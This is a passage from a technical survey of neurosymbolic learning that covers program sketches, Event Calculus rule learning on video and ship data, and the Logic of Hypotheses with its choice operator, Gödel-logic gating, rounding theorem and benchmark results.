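
A more detailed sketch also helped slightly with adding long numbers, where the program goes through the columns and the slots work out each digit and the carry. The more detailed sketch, "Choose", has one slot for the carry and another for the digit, and it was perfect at every length tested. "Manipulate" has a single slot that writes both values directly into the machine's memory. When trained on one-digit numbers, it got 98.6% of positions right on short tests, and it needed longer training examples to become perfect. Manhaeve and colleagues used the Choose design in DeepProbLog, with one network for the digit and one for the carry.

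The most realistic test was on school word problems, such as working out how many roses a florist has after starting with 50, selling 15 and picking another 21. The sketch has four slots to fill: the order of the three numbers, the operation for the first two, whether to swap the result with the third number, and the second operation. With six orders, four operations and two swap options, there are 6 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 192 ways to fill them. One of these calculates (50 − 15) + 21 = 56. A network reads the text and fills the slots, and it learns only from the final answers. Bošnjak and colleagues reached 96.0% accuracy, and DeepProbLog later reached 96.5%. An ordinary sequence network scored 95.0%, but it needed the correct equations for training. The sketch therefore helped mainly by reducing labelling work, with only a small gain in accuracy, and it covers only problems with up to three numbers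 and two operations.

Nye, Hewitt and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Infer Program Sketches*, reversed the roles with SketchAdapt, a system in which the network writes the sketch and a symbolic search fills the gaps. Given a few lists and the even numbers from each, the network might write a sketch that filters a list but leaves open which numbers to keep. The search then finds the condition "divisible by two".

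SketchAdapt also learns how much detail to put in the sketch. For each training program, the system draws a random time limit and trains the network to write the least detailed sketch that the search could complete within that limit. The search tries the most probable fillings first, so it reaches a filling with a probability of 1 in 3,000 within 3,000 attempts, which takes about a second. The number of possible fillings grows exponentially with the size of the gap, so the network has to write more of the code itself when a program is unusually long. People don't have to write the sketches, but they must supply a programming language and many solved tasks for training.

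### Learning when events begin and end

The tasks so far had a known answer, and each example was independent of the others. Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026), in *XLOG*, tested rule learning on surveillance video and ship movements, using the Event Calculus, a logic of events and their effects. A fluent is something that can be true at one time and false at another, such as "these two people are meeting". Initiation rules specify when a fluent starts, and termination rules specify when it stops. Under the law of inertia, which is the same for every task, a fluent continues until something ends it. This law is given, but the initiation and termination rules are missing.

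The learner also needs relations to build rules from. For the CAVIAR video data, these included "both people are active", "both are inactive" and "the two are close". Dubrovin and colleagues allowed at most three conditions per rule and four rules per theory. The search grows quickly with the number of relations. Eleven relations form 231 combinations of up to three conditions, ignoring negation, and a twelfth raises this to 298.

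Dubrovin and colleagues guarded against rules that fit by chance. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times and recorded the best score any candidate rule reached on each shuffle. The system returned a rule only if its score on the real labels beat 95% of those scores.

In all ten rounds of cross-validation on the CAVIAR data, in the form other researchers had used, the system learned that a meeting begins when two people are active and close together. Of the frames it marked as meetings, 66% were correct, and it found 83% of the actual meeting frames. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.733. Published F1 scores on the same data were 0.735 for handwritten rules and 0.78 to 0.89 for other rule learners, although the test conditions differed.

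The system learned no termination rule, so by inertia it treated every meeting as continuing for as long as both people were in view, even if they had walked apart. This was the main source of false alarms. With two extra relations for people moving apart, F1 rose to 0.778. But the researchers chose those relations after seeing the errors and tested them on the same data.

More seriously, two of the original videos appeared in both the training and test files, and one video contributed 855 duplicated frames. When Dubrovin and colleagues removed the duplicates and kept all footage of a scene on the same side of each split, F1 for meetings fell from 0.733 to 0.

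The rule search was working, but it had too few varied examples of meetings. One group of related scenes contained 1,323 of the 1,812 frames that showed a meeting. When the system learned directly which frames showed a meeting, without inertia, it usually chose the rule that two people are meeting if both are inactive and close together. That rule fits this group of scenes but covers none of the other 489 meeting frames. Training on the group therefore produced a rule that failed on other scenes, and leaving it out left too little evidence for any rule. The cleaned data contained only 11 usable examples of a meeting starting. The search for initiation rules found nothing in nine of ten rounds, and the one rule it found produced only false alarms. The direct method still reached an F1 of 0.445 for "moving", meaning that two people walk together.

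This also casts doubt on the published results for meetings, which come from the same flawed data. It isn't clear how well any of those systems would do on unfamiliar scenes.

Dubrovin and colleagues also tried to learn the relation "close" from coordinates, without distance labels. On the original data, with the direct method, the learned relation gave an average F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.791 for a hand-set distance threshold. In the search for initiation rules, the same approach scored 0.001. The network had learned a reasonable notion of distance, but it detected too few of the rare moments when a meeting starts for the search to accept a rule that used the relation.

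The ship data had far more events, with 3,548 intervals in which two vessels met at sea. The labels came from a hand-written rule, and the experiment tested whether the system could reconstruct it. The vocabulary lacked the rule's requirement that an encounter last at least 240 seconds and its exclusion of tugs and pilot boats. Before running the search, the researchers calculated that the rest of the rule would find every meeting, but that only 49% of its detections would be correct. That gave an expected F1 of 0.66, and the search scored 0.675.

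Learning a weight for each candidate rule raised this to 0.740, with fewer false alarms but more missed meetings. Only one rule in each round had enough weight to affect the predictions, so the weighted model behaved like a single, more selective hard rule. That rule required two vessels in open water to have stopped and to have just come close to each other.

Adding a relation for encounters that last at least 240 seconds raised F1 to 0.997, with or without weights. A live monitoring system couldn't evaluate that relation at the start of an encounter, because it depends on how long the encounter lasts.

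## A language for partly given formulas: the Logic of Hypotheses

Inductive logic programming can complete a rule base, and a neural network can fill a gap in a program, but each accepts partial knowledge only in its own format. The Logic of Hypotheses adds one operator to propositional logic, the choice operator, to handle several kinds of partial knowledge. The user writes the known parts of a formula as usual and lists alternatives for the rest. Software turns the result into a differentiable function, and gradient descent selects one alternative from each list. Bizzaro and Daniele released the method as a preprint in 2025 and presented it in July 2026 at KR, a conference on knowledge representation and reasoning, where it won KR Inc.'s Marco Cadoli Distinguished Student Paper Prize.

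### The choice operator

A choice is a list of formulas in square brackets, so [b, c] stands for either *b* or *c*. One line of grammar defines the whole language:

$$\Phi ::= \top \mid \bot \mid v \mid \lnot\Phi_1 \mid \Phi_1 \land \Phi_2 \mid \Phi_1 \lor \Phi_2 \mid [\Phi_1, \ldots, \Phi_n]$$

Here *v* is any proposition, ⊤ is a formula that is always true, and ⊥ is one that is always false. A choice can hold any finite number of formulas, and these can contain further choices.

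An expression in this language represents a set of ordinary formulas, its hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$. Bizzaro and Daniele give rules for working it out from the inside. A proposition stands only for itself, as do ⊤ and ⊥, and the remaining rules are:

$$\mathcal{H}(\lnot\Phi) = \{\lnot\varphi \mid \varphi \in \mathcal{H}(\Phi)\}$$
$$\mathcal{H}(\Phi_1 \land \Phi_2) = \{\varphi \land \psi \mid \varphi \in \mathcal{H}(\Phi_1),\ \psi \in \mathcal{H}(\Phi_2)\}$$
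$$\mathcal{H}([\Phi_1, \ldots, \Phi_n]) = \mathcal{H}(\Phi_1) \cup \ldots \cup \mathcal{H}(\Phi_n)$$

The rules for AND and OR both combine every formula on the left with every formula on the right, while the rule for a choice pools the formulas of its options.

Take the garden engineer who knows only that the warning rule is "it is raining" (*a*) AND one other literal, about the sprinkler (*b*) or the pump (*c*). One way to write this is *a* ∧ [[b, c], ¬[b, c]], which unfolds in four steps:

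1. The inner choice [b, c] gives *b* and *c*.
2. Its negation gives ¬*b* and ¬*c*.
3. The outer choice pools them into *b*, *c*, ¬*b* and ¬*c*.
4. AND combines each of these with *a*, which gives a ∧ b, a ∧ c, a ∧ ¬b and a ∧ ¬c.

The engineer could get the same four rules from *a* ∧ [b, c, ¬b, ¬c]. The unfolding is mechanical and can produce useless formulas. For example, the space of [a, [b, c]] ∧ ¬[c, d] has six formulas, including c ∧ ¬c, which is never true.

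A user could represent any finite set of formulas as one long choice. Separate choices are usually much more compact, because each option needs one learnable weight. Ten choices between two options need 20 weights and represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, whereas one long choice between those combinations would need 1,024. ∂ILP also needs a weight for every combination, since it gives one to each pair of clauses.

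Sometimes the same unknown appears in several places. Suppose the pump should run exactly when some signal is on, and the signal is either the rain or the sprinkler. The engineer can name the choice and use the name twice:

$$\varphi := [a, b] \qquad (\varphi \land c) \lor (\lnot\varphi \land \lnot c)$$

This leaves two formulas, one with rain as the signal and one with the sprinkler. If the engineer wrote [a, b] in both places instead, the two choices would be independent, giving four formulas. One of the extra two is (a ∧ c) ∨ (¬b ∧ ¬c), which takes rain as the signal in one half and the sprinkler in the other. During training, all uses of a name share the same weights. A name can refer to other names, but the references must not form a cycle.

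### Writing down what is known

The next table gives a formula for each level of knowledge. In the wildfire problem, the *r*'s are candidate definitions of "fuel", "dry" and "trigger".

| What people know | Formula |
|---|---|
| The whole rule | An ordinary formula without choices |
| A pool of rules, some of which hold | [r₁, ⊤] ∧ [r₂, ⊤] ∧ … ∧ [rₙ, ⊤] |
| Groups of rules, with one right rule in each | [r₁₁, r₁₂, …] ∧ [r₂₁, r₂₂, …] ∧ … |
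| A reliable but incomplete rule base *K* | K ∧ Φ, where Φ contains choices |
| A required form, such as an OR of three literals | [L] ∨ [L] ∨ [L], where *L* lists every proposition and its negation |
| Only the propositions | Layers of AND and OR formulas with a choice for every input |

The pool formula works because ⊤ has no effect inside an AND, so selecting ⊤ discards the rule. If the fuel rule is certain, it goes outside the brackets, and each candidate in the other two groups goes inside brackets as a choice between itself and ⊤.

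Each *r* in a pool can be any formula, even a complete rule base, so a user could pool the rule bases of several experts and use the data to choose among them. When all the candidates are clauses, the result resembles KENN, which learns a weight for each clause. KENN's weights stay continuous, though, while a choice ends with each clause either included or excluded.

Templates can be quite specific. Some logic programs accept only if-then rules with a single conclusion, which as clauses have exactly one literal without a negation. For the three garden propositions, the template is

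$$[\lnot a, \bot] \lor [\lnot b, \bot] \lor [\lnot c, \bot] \lor [a, b, c]$$

The last choice sets the conclusion, and each of the others includes or omits a condition. Selecting ⊥ omits the condition, because ⊥ has no effect inside an OR. For example, selecting ⊥, ¬*b*, ⊥ and *c* gives ¬*b* ∨ *c*, which means "if the sprinkler is on, the pump is running". The template has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 formulas. Half of them are always true because the conclusion is also one of the conditions, as in "if the sprinkler is on, the sprinkler is on". Every rule learned with the template has the required form.

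With no rules given, an AND formula can contain the choice [x, ¬x, ⊤] for each input *x*, so each input is positive, negated or absent. An OR formula on top has a choice [n, ⊥] for each AND formula *n*. The soft AND and OR networks of Wang and colleagues are a special case of this design with product logic.

### Turning a choice into gates

Gradient descent can't work with a list of formulas directly, so the software replaces each choice with an ordinary formula. It gives every option Φᵢ a gate *wᵢ*, a number between 0 and 1, and connects the gates to the options in one of two ways:

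$$\text{OR form:}\quad (w_1 \land \Phi_1) \lor \ldots \lor (w_n \land \Phi_n)$$
$$\text{AND form:}\quad (\lnot w_1 \lor \Phi_1) \land \ldots \land (\lnot w_n \lor \Phi_n)$$

Suppose the choice is [b, c], with a gate of 1 for *b* and 0 for *c*. The OR form, (1 ∧ b) ∨ (0 ∧ c), and the AND form, (0 ∨ b) ∧ (1 ∨ c), both equal *b*. But if both gates were 1, the OR form would give b ∨ c and the AND form would give b ∧ c, so the method has to ensure that exactly one gate counts as "on".

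Under Gödel logic, AND takes the minimum and OR takes the maximum, so the two forms become

$$\max_i \min(w_i, \Phi_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_i \max(1 - w_i, \Phi_i)$$

The software doesn't store the gates themselves. For each option it stores a value *z*, which can be any real number, and computes the gates from these values in three steps:

1. During training, it adds random noise to each stored value. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, with a scale β that the designer sets.
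2. It calculates the mean of the two largest results and subtracts it from all of them.
3. It divides each result by a temperature *T*, also set by the designer, and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The largest value lies above the mean of the top two and all the others lie below it, so exactly one value is positive after the subtraction. The sigmoid is above 0.5 only for positive inputs, so exactly one gate exceeds 0.5. Softmax doesn't guarantee this, because it could produce 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and rounding at 0.5 would then turn every option off.

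The engineer might use the three-way choice in *a* ∧ [b, c, ¬b]. With β = 1 and *T* = 1, a single training step could look like this:

| | b | c | ¬b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Noise | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| After subtracting the mean of 1.3 and 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| Gate | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Although *b* has the highest stored value, the noise makes the model use *c* in this step. With Gumbel noise, the model chooses each option with exactly its softmax probability, calculated from the stored values divided by β. Here it would choose *b* 54% of the time, *c* 30% and ¬*b* 16%. With β = 0.4, it would choose *b* 79% of the time. After training, the software switches the noise off, so the model always chooses the option with the highest stored value.

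Because of these probabilities, a user can also favour an option by how they write the choice. If all stored values start equal, [a, b, c] selects *a* a third of the time, and [a, a, b, c] selects it half the time. The nested choice [a, [b, c]] also selects *a* half the time, because the outer choice has only two options.

Suppose that in the training example it is raining, the sprinkler is on and the pump is off, and the correct answer is to warn. With the gates in the table, the OR form outputs the maximum of min(0.43, 1), min(0.57, 0) and min(0.25, 0), which is 0.43. Only the gate for *b* determines this number, so only that gate gets a gradient. Because the gate depends on the difference between the top two values, the gradient raises the stored value of *b* and lowers that of *c* by the same amount. With cross-entropy as the loss and a learning rate of 0.15, a plain gradient step moves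 *b* from 1.00 to 1.04 and *c* from 0.40 to 0.36, and leaves ¬*b* unchanged.

### When to use each form

Bizzaro and Daniele recommend the AND form for a choice inside an AND and the OR form for a choice inside an OR. They reverse this advice under a negation. For example, they would use the OR form for the first choice in ¬[a, b] ∧ [b, c] and the AND form for the second.

Their reason has to do with examples that provide no evidence. Take the choice [r, ⊤] in a pool of rules. The gates of a two-way choice always add up to 1, so if *r* has the gate *w*, ⊤ has 1 − *w*. The two forms simplify to

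$$\text{AND form:}\ \max(1 - w,\ r) \qquad \text{OR form:}\ \max(\min(w, r),\ 1 - w)$$

If the rule is false for an example, both forms equal 1 − *w*, so a positive label pushes the model towards dropping the rule. If the rule is true, keeping it and dropping it would give the same answer, so the gate should stay where it is. The AND form then equals 1 whatever the gate's value, so it sends no gradient. The OR form equals the larger of *w* and 1 − *w*, which is 0.6 whether *w* is 0.6 or 0.4. If that is the lowest value in the whole formula, a positive label pushes *w* up from 0.6 but down from 0.4. The example therefore strengthens the model's current choice, although it contains no information about the rule.

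Bizzaro and Daniele tested the advice on artificial data with ten propositions. They generated random clauses of two to five literals, used some to label all 1,024 possible situations, and mixed those clauses with misleading ones. The model trained on three quarters of the situations and had to select the right clauses. The recommended form reached higher F1 scores in fewer steps in all three set-ups: a pool of rules joined by AND, a pool joined by OR, and groups with one right rule each. Bizzaro and Daniele add that both forms generally work well.

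### Why rounding changes no answers

After training, the user wants an ordinary formula. The software selects the option whose gate is above 0.5 in each choice and discards the others. In most differentiable rule learners, this kind of step can reduce accuracy. Gödel logic avoids the loss because of a theorem that Daniele and van Krieken (2026), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, prove. Let ρ be the function that rounds a truth value to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 if it is below. For every formula φ and all inputs *x₁* to *xₙ*,

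$$\rho\bigl(\varphi(x_1, \ldots, x_n)\bigr) = \varphi\bigl(\rho(x_1), \ldots, \rho(x_n)\bigr)$$

Rounding the inputs and then applying ordinary logic therefore gives the same result as computing with the continuous values and rounding at the end. The proof checks each operation:

- **NOT:** 1 − *x* is above 0.5 exactly when *x* is below 0.5.
- **AND:** min(*x*, *y*) is above 0.5 exactly when both *x* and *y* are.
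- **OR:** max(*x*, *y*) is above 0.5 exactly when at least one of them is.

Every formula is built from these three operations, so the result carries over from the inputs to the whole formula one operation at a time. The value 0.5 is an exception because 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but a continuous value is almost never exactly 0.5.

In the Logic of Hypotheses, the gates are additional inputs to the formula, so the theorem covers them too. The extracted formula gives the same yes-or-no answer as the continuous model for every possible input, including inputs not in the training data. This holds throughout training, so a developer could stop halfway and print a formula that matches the model's behaviour.

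Product logic fails this test. Bizzaro and Daniele use the choice [a, b] in the OR form, with gates of 0.6 and 0.4 and truth values of 0.7 for *a* and 0 for *b*. Product logic gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is below 0.5, so the continuous model outputs "false". If the values are rounded first, *a* and its gate both become 1, so the extracted formula evaluates to "true". Gödel logic gives max(min(0.6, 0.7), min(0.4, 0)) = 0.6, which is also "true". Product logic still fails here in the AND form, where it gives 0.82 × 0.6 = 0.49. Łukasiewicz logic fails in the OR form, where it gives 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3.

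The theorem covers only outputs that the model computes with AND, OR and NOT and rounds at 0.5. It doesn't apply to Gerlach's worst case, in which a prediction was the sum of a thousand small contributions. It also doesn't directly cover a model that picks the highest of several class scores, since that score could be below 0.5. For such tasks, Bizzaro and Daniele subtract the mean of the top two scores in the final layer as well, so that exactly one class is above 0.5. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the extracted formula is correct, because if training selected a bad rule, the formula reproduces its errors exactly.

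### Gradient descent as a local search

Gödel logic has a serious weakness in training, which Daniele and van Krieken explain by comparing it with older programs for the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task of finding truth values that make a formula true. A local search program starts with a random assignment and, while the formula is false, flips one variable in a clause that isn't yet true. Daniele and van Krieken show that gradient steps under Gödel logic do the same thing.

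They work with the scores of a neural network before the sigmoid. These scores can be any real number, with positive values for true and negative values for false. NOT changes the sign, and AND and OR are still the minimum and maximum. At each AND or OR, the result depends on just one of the inputs, so a single path leads from the whole formula down to a single proposition *p*. Only this proposition gets a gradient. If *B* is 1 for true and −1 for false, the slope is

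$$\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial p} = B(\varphi)\, B(p)$$

A step that increases the formula's value moves *p* away from zero if the formula is true, so no truth value changes. If the formula is false, the step moves *p* towards zero, and *p* eventually changes sign. When a CNF formula is false, the path always goes through a false clause, because false clauses have negative values and the minimum selects the lowest one. Many steps only shift a score, but each step that changes a truth value flips a variable in a false clause, as a local search program would.

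Such a search can get stuck. One of their examples is (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬b. In the garden, it requires that it is raining or the sprinkler is on, and that the sprinkler is off. The only solution is rain with the sprinkler off. Suppose the search starts at *a* = −1 and *b* = −0.2, with steps of 0.3:

| Step | a | b | a ∨ b | ¬b | What the gradient does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Raises *b* to make the first clause true |
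| 1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Lowers *b* to make the second clause true |
| 2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Raises *b* again |

The solution requires raising *a*, but the first clause takes the maximum of *a* and *b*, and *b* is always higher. The gradient therefore never reaches *a*, and the search alternates between two wrong answers indefinitely.

Daniele and van Krieken's remedy, the Gödel trick, adds new random noise to every score at each step. If the noise at step 0 is 0.9 for *a* and 0 for *b*, the model computes with *a* = −0.1 and *b* = −0.2. The first clause now depends on *a*, so the gradient raises the stored score of *a* from −1 to −0.7. This change remains after the noise is discarded. After enough such steps, *a* becomes positive and the search can settle on the solution. The three steps that produce the gates in the Logic of Hypotheses are a version of this trick for choices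 with several options.

The noise also connects Gödel logic to probability. The earlier sprinkler formula, (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c), had a weighted model count of 0.475 when the three propositions had probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. With scores of 0, −2.20 and −1.10 and noise from the logistic distribution, the propositions are true in 50%, 10% and 25% of random draws, and the formula is true in 47.5%. Daniele and van Krieken prove that the two values match for every formula. The noisy model can therefore estimate the weighted model count by sampling, but they point out that the theorem doesn't extend to the slopes of the count. During training, the method still behaves like a local search, except that it now adjusts the probability of each flip.

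### Tests on satisfiability problems and Sudoku

To see how much the noise helps, Daniele and van Krieken tested each method on problems that have a solution from SATLIB, a public collection of SAT problems. They ran each method 100 times per problem with different starting points. The table shows the percentage of problems that each method solved at least once. It omits two other families of random problems, which gave results similar to the first row for uniform noise.

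| Problem family | Product logic | Gödel logic | Gödel, logistic noise | Gödel, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas | 6.6 | 11.5 | 57.5 | 99.4 |
| Graph colouring | 0 | 1.2 | 20.3 | 80.2 |
| Altered graph colouring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38.0 |
| All-interval series | 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Planning | 0 | 0 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| DIMACS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.4 |
| Beijing | 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
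| Quasigroups | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Bounded model checking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without noise, Gödel logic rarely solved larger problems. On formulas with 20 propositions and 91 clauses, it solved 94.9% of problems at least once, but only 7.6% of individual runs succeeded. With uniform noise, 99.4% of runs succeeded. On formulas with 100 propositions, Gödel logic solved one problem in a thousand without noise and all of them with uniform noise. Łukasiewicz logic failed on every problem of the smallest size, so Daniele and van Krieken left it out of the larger comparison.

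Noise wasn't enough for every search. No method solved any problem from bounded model checking, a technique for finding errors in hardware and software designs. Logistic noise occasionally solved quasigroup problems, but uniform noise never did, and neither solved any of the planning problems about logistics. Uniform noise solved every colouring problem on graphs with 100 points, but only 1% of those on graphs with 200. Daniele and van Krieken suggest adding techniques from other local search programs, such as a list of recent moves that the search must not undo. They compared their method only with other fuzzy logics, so these results don't show how it would do against a dedicated SAT solver. Like other local search methods, it can't prove that a formula has no solution.

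In the Logic of Hypotheses, a choice between a rule and ⊤ effectively uses logistic noise, because the difference between two Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution. On SAT problems, logistic noise nearly always did worse than uniform noise. It isn't clear whether uniform noise would also be better for selecting rules, because a training set provides many examples and each one may push the search in a different direction.

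The second test combined Gödel logic with a neural network. In Visual Sudoku, the input is a 9 × 9 grid of handwritten digits, and the model must decide whether the grid is valid. The network received the complete rules but no labels for individual digits. The rules consist of 7,290 clauses, each of which forbids one digit from appearing in both of two particular cells in the same row, column or block.

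| Method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 51.2% | not given |
| NeuPSL | 51.5% | not given |
| A-NeSI | 62.3% | 20.3 min |
| Gödel logic without noise | 61.2% | 20.5 min |
| Gödel logic with noise | 63.0% | 8.5 min |

The bottom three accuracies are statistically indistinguishable, so there is no evidence that the noise improved the model's answers on this task. The time saving came from another part of the method. The network must assign exactly one digit to each cell, and subtracting the mean of the top two scores enforces this with little computation. The version without noise needed slower calculations. All the accuracies are low partly because small reading errors build up, as they do when adding long numbers. A network that reads 99.4% of digits correctly reads a whole grid of 81 digits correctly only 61% of the time.

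Training also needed a workaround because the minimum passes a gradient to only one of the 7,290 clauses. Daniele and van Krieken first trained on every clause separately, then combined the clauses into one formula in a second phase. This was possible because the rules were known and all of them had to hold for the valid grids used in training. It would not work in the same way for a pool of doubtful rules, where the model shouldn't be trained to satisfy every candidate. With such a pool, each example adjusts at most a few stored values, and many varied examples are needed for training to reach all of the model's choices.

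### What the language cannot express

The Logic of Hypotheses is propositional, so it can't state a rule about arbitrary objects, such as the grandparent rule. It also can't define a relation in terms of itself, the way the road-map program defined "reach", because names must not refer to each other in a circle. Bizzaro and Daniele outline a first-order version in which "for all" becomes a long AND over the available objects and "there exists" becomes a long OR. Choices could then include formulas with variables. The main obstacle is again the number of ground rules. With Gödel logic, the gradient from each example would also pass through only one of them.

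Every choice has a finite list of options, and learning can't add to it. If the right definition of "dry" is missing from the six candidates, the model can only select the least harmful of them. A user who suspects this can add a general rule-learning formula as one more option, though this makes the search larger. Numerical features also have to be divided into intervals before training, as in the networks of Wang and colleagues.

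People also have to write the candidates, or at least the propositions and the layer sizes. This was easy in the wildfire problem because Bizzaro and Daniele knew the right rules and put them in the pool. A language model could draft candidates for a real task, as GPT-5-mini does in NeSyS, but the choice operator would still select only from those drafts.

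## Experiments that vary how much logic is given

Bizzaro and Daniele tested their Logic of Hypotheses on small artificial problems and standard benchmarks, but they varied the amount of given logic only in the artificial problems.

### The wildfire task

Each of the 2,048 examples in the wildfire problem consists of a computer-drawn aerial image and seven true-or-false features, such as wind and lightning. The label is whether the risk of wildfire is high. The correct rule joins three definitions with AND:

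- **Fuel:** there is forest, or there is dry vegetation and wind.
- **Dry:** humidity is low, or the temperature is high and it hasn't rained.
- **Trigger:** there is lightning, there are power lines, or the area is not isolated.

The model receives the seven features directly, but it has to learn to recognise forest and dry vegetation in the images without labels for either. Some images also contain houses or rivers, which have nothing to do with the risk.

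Bizzaro and Daniele added 12 plausible but wrong definitions to the three correct ones. For example, one counts only forest as fuel, and another requires low humidity, high temperature and no rain all at once. They then compared four levels of knowledge:

| What the model receives | What it has to choose | Open selections |
|---|---|---|
| The correct rule | Nothing | 1 |
| Groups of 4, 6 and 5 candidates | One candidate from each group | 120 |
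| The fuel rule and 11 other candidates | Whether to keep each of the 11 | 2,048 |
| All 15 candidates | Whether to keep each of the 15 | 32,768 |

At every level, exactly one selection gives the correct rule. Bizzaro and Daniele trained each version 20 times on three quarters of the examples and tested it on the rest. They published average training curves, without a table of scores, and reported that richer prior knowledge gave better performance. With the correct rule, the network learned to recognise both forest and dry vegetation accurately from the risk labels alone.

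This order is expected, since full knowledge leaves the fewest selections open and the free choice among 15 candidates leaves the most. Comparing the two middle levels would be more informative, because neither set of open selections contains the other, but Bizzaro and Daniele don't discuss which helped more.

Accuracy is also a weak guide to whether the model found the right rule. Each of the seven features is true half the time. If forest and dry vegetation are also true half the time, about 34% of the examples have a high risk. A model that dropped the trigger rule would be right 95% of the time, because a trigger is missing in only one example in eight and matters only if there is also fuel and the conditions are dry. A model that counted only forest as fuel would be right 93% of the time. The model can drop the trigger rule at the two levels where it decides whether to keep each trigger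 candidate, but not when it has to pick one candidate from each group.

Bizzaro and Daniele also did not include an ordinary neural network or a model that had to learn the wildfire rule without any candidates. The results therefore show that a narrower list of candidates helped, but not how much having any list helped compared with having none.

### The comparison with ∂ILP

Bizzaro and Daniele compared their method, the Logic of Hypotheses, with a version of ∂ILP that they had modified to choose among the same candidate rules. The modified ∂ILP used product logic, gave each candidate a learnable weight, and had about as much freedom in choosing rules as their method.

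The Logic of Hypotheses did better at all three levels that left something to choose. Its lead was larger at the two with the most open selections, where each candidate could be kept or dropped.

This is some evidence that the Logic of Hypotheses handles large sets of candidates better. But Bizzaro and Daniele, who developed it, adapted the other method for a task it was not designed for. The two methods also differ in several ways, since the Logic of Hypotheses uses Gödel logic, adds noise during training and makes a definite choice at every step. Bizzaro and Daniele did not vary these features one at a time, so the lead could come from any of them. They also did not test symbolic learners such as NSIL, which can combine given rules with learned ones and train an image network.

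### How many wrong candidates are too many?

In a separate experiment, Bizzaro and Daniele varied the number of right and wrong candidates. They reused the artificial problems with ten propositions from their comparison of the AND and OR forms of a choice. The inputs were already symbols, so the model only had to select clauses.

The number of correct clauses the model had to find mattered most. As it increased, the F1 score fell and training slowed. The number of misleading clauses had less effect, at least while it was similar to the number of correct ones. This is encouraging for an expert who wants to include a few doubtful rules, and it agrees with Towell and Shavlik's finding that random extra rules did little harm to KBANN. However, wrong candidates outnumber right ones four to one in the wildfire pool, so the result may not apply there.

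Part of the effect of the correct clauses may come from uneven data. A clause with three literals is true in seven out of eight situations. If the clauses are independent, five all hold in 51% of situations, but 20 all hold in only 7%, so few examples are positive. Bizzaro and Daniele found that a shortage of positive examples was especially harmful when the clauses were joined by AND.

### A smaller space that was harder to learn

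The most surprising result comes from a comparison of five rule templates, with 20 runs each. The target formula was an AND of five clauses over ten propositions, *v₁* to *v₁₀*. Each clause was an if-then rule with two conditions, such as "if *v₃* and *v₈*, then *v₇*", which can be written as ¬v₃ ∨ ¬v₈ ∨ v₇. Bizzaro and Daniele labelled all 1,024 possible situations with this formula and trained on three quarters of them.

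The number of selections for each template is the product of the number of options for each choice. For instance, a three-literal if-then clause has ten options for each of its two conditions and ten for its conclusion, which makes 1,000 selections per clause and 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ for five clauses. Some of these selections give the same formula, because the five clauses can come in any of 120 orders and the two conditions of each clause in either order. The correct formula therefore appears 120 × 2⁵ = 3,840 times.

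| Template | Selections | Correct selections | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any five clauses | 7 × 10²³ | 120 | Slightly worse than with if-then clauses |
| Five if-then clauses | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 120 | Best of the three templates that fix only the form |
| Five if-then clauses with three literals | 10¹⁵ | 3,840 | Worst of all |
| Five if-then clauses, one given in full | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 24 | Better than with any template that fixes only the form |
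| Five if-then clauses, conclusions given | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | Better than with any template that fixes only the form |

Giving the model some of the rules' content helped. Restricting their form to if-then clauses helped slightly. Also fixing their length made learning worse, even though it removed more than 99.99% of the remaining selections. The three-literal template and the one with given conclusions have almost the same number of selections. Picking selections at random would find the correct formula about 4,000 times as often with the three-literal template, yet gradient descent did worse with it.

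Bizzaro and Daniele offer two possible explanations. The first is that all ten propositions in the three-literal template compete for the same place, so raising one means lowering another. In the other templates, each condition is included or left out separately, so training can add *v₃* to a clause without affecting *v₈*. The second explanation is that the order of the literals affects the model but not the formula. If a clause needs *v₃* and *v₈* as conditions, either place could hold either one. Both places may start moving towards *v₃*, and one of them then has to switch to *v₈*.

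Bizzaro and Daniele did not test either explanation. They also used the same learning rate, noise and temperature for all five templates, so the three-literal template might have done better with different settings. With every template, several of the 20 runs found a completely correct formula, and they suggest training several times and keeping the best result.

The number of formulas a specification rules out is a poor guide to how much the specification helps, and the shape of the remaining choices can matter more.

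### Learning without any given rules

The larger tests gave the model only propositions and layers of AND and OR formulas to fill in. The first used 12 public datasets of 100 to 67,557 examples each, covering problems such as predicting a person's income, recognising letters and telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Bizzaro and Daniele tuned each method for each dataset and scored it with F1, averaged so that every class counts equally. The table gives the mean over all 12 datasets and the results for the three where the Logic of Hypotheses scored furthest below the neural network.

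| Method | All 12 datasets | Chess, 18 classes | Letters, 26 classes | Connect-4, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Multilayer logical perceptron | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Rules extracted from the perceptron | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Logic of Hypotheses | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
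| Logic gate network, before discretisation | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

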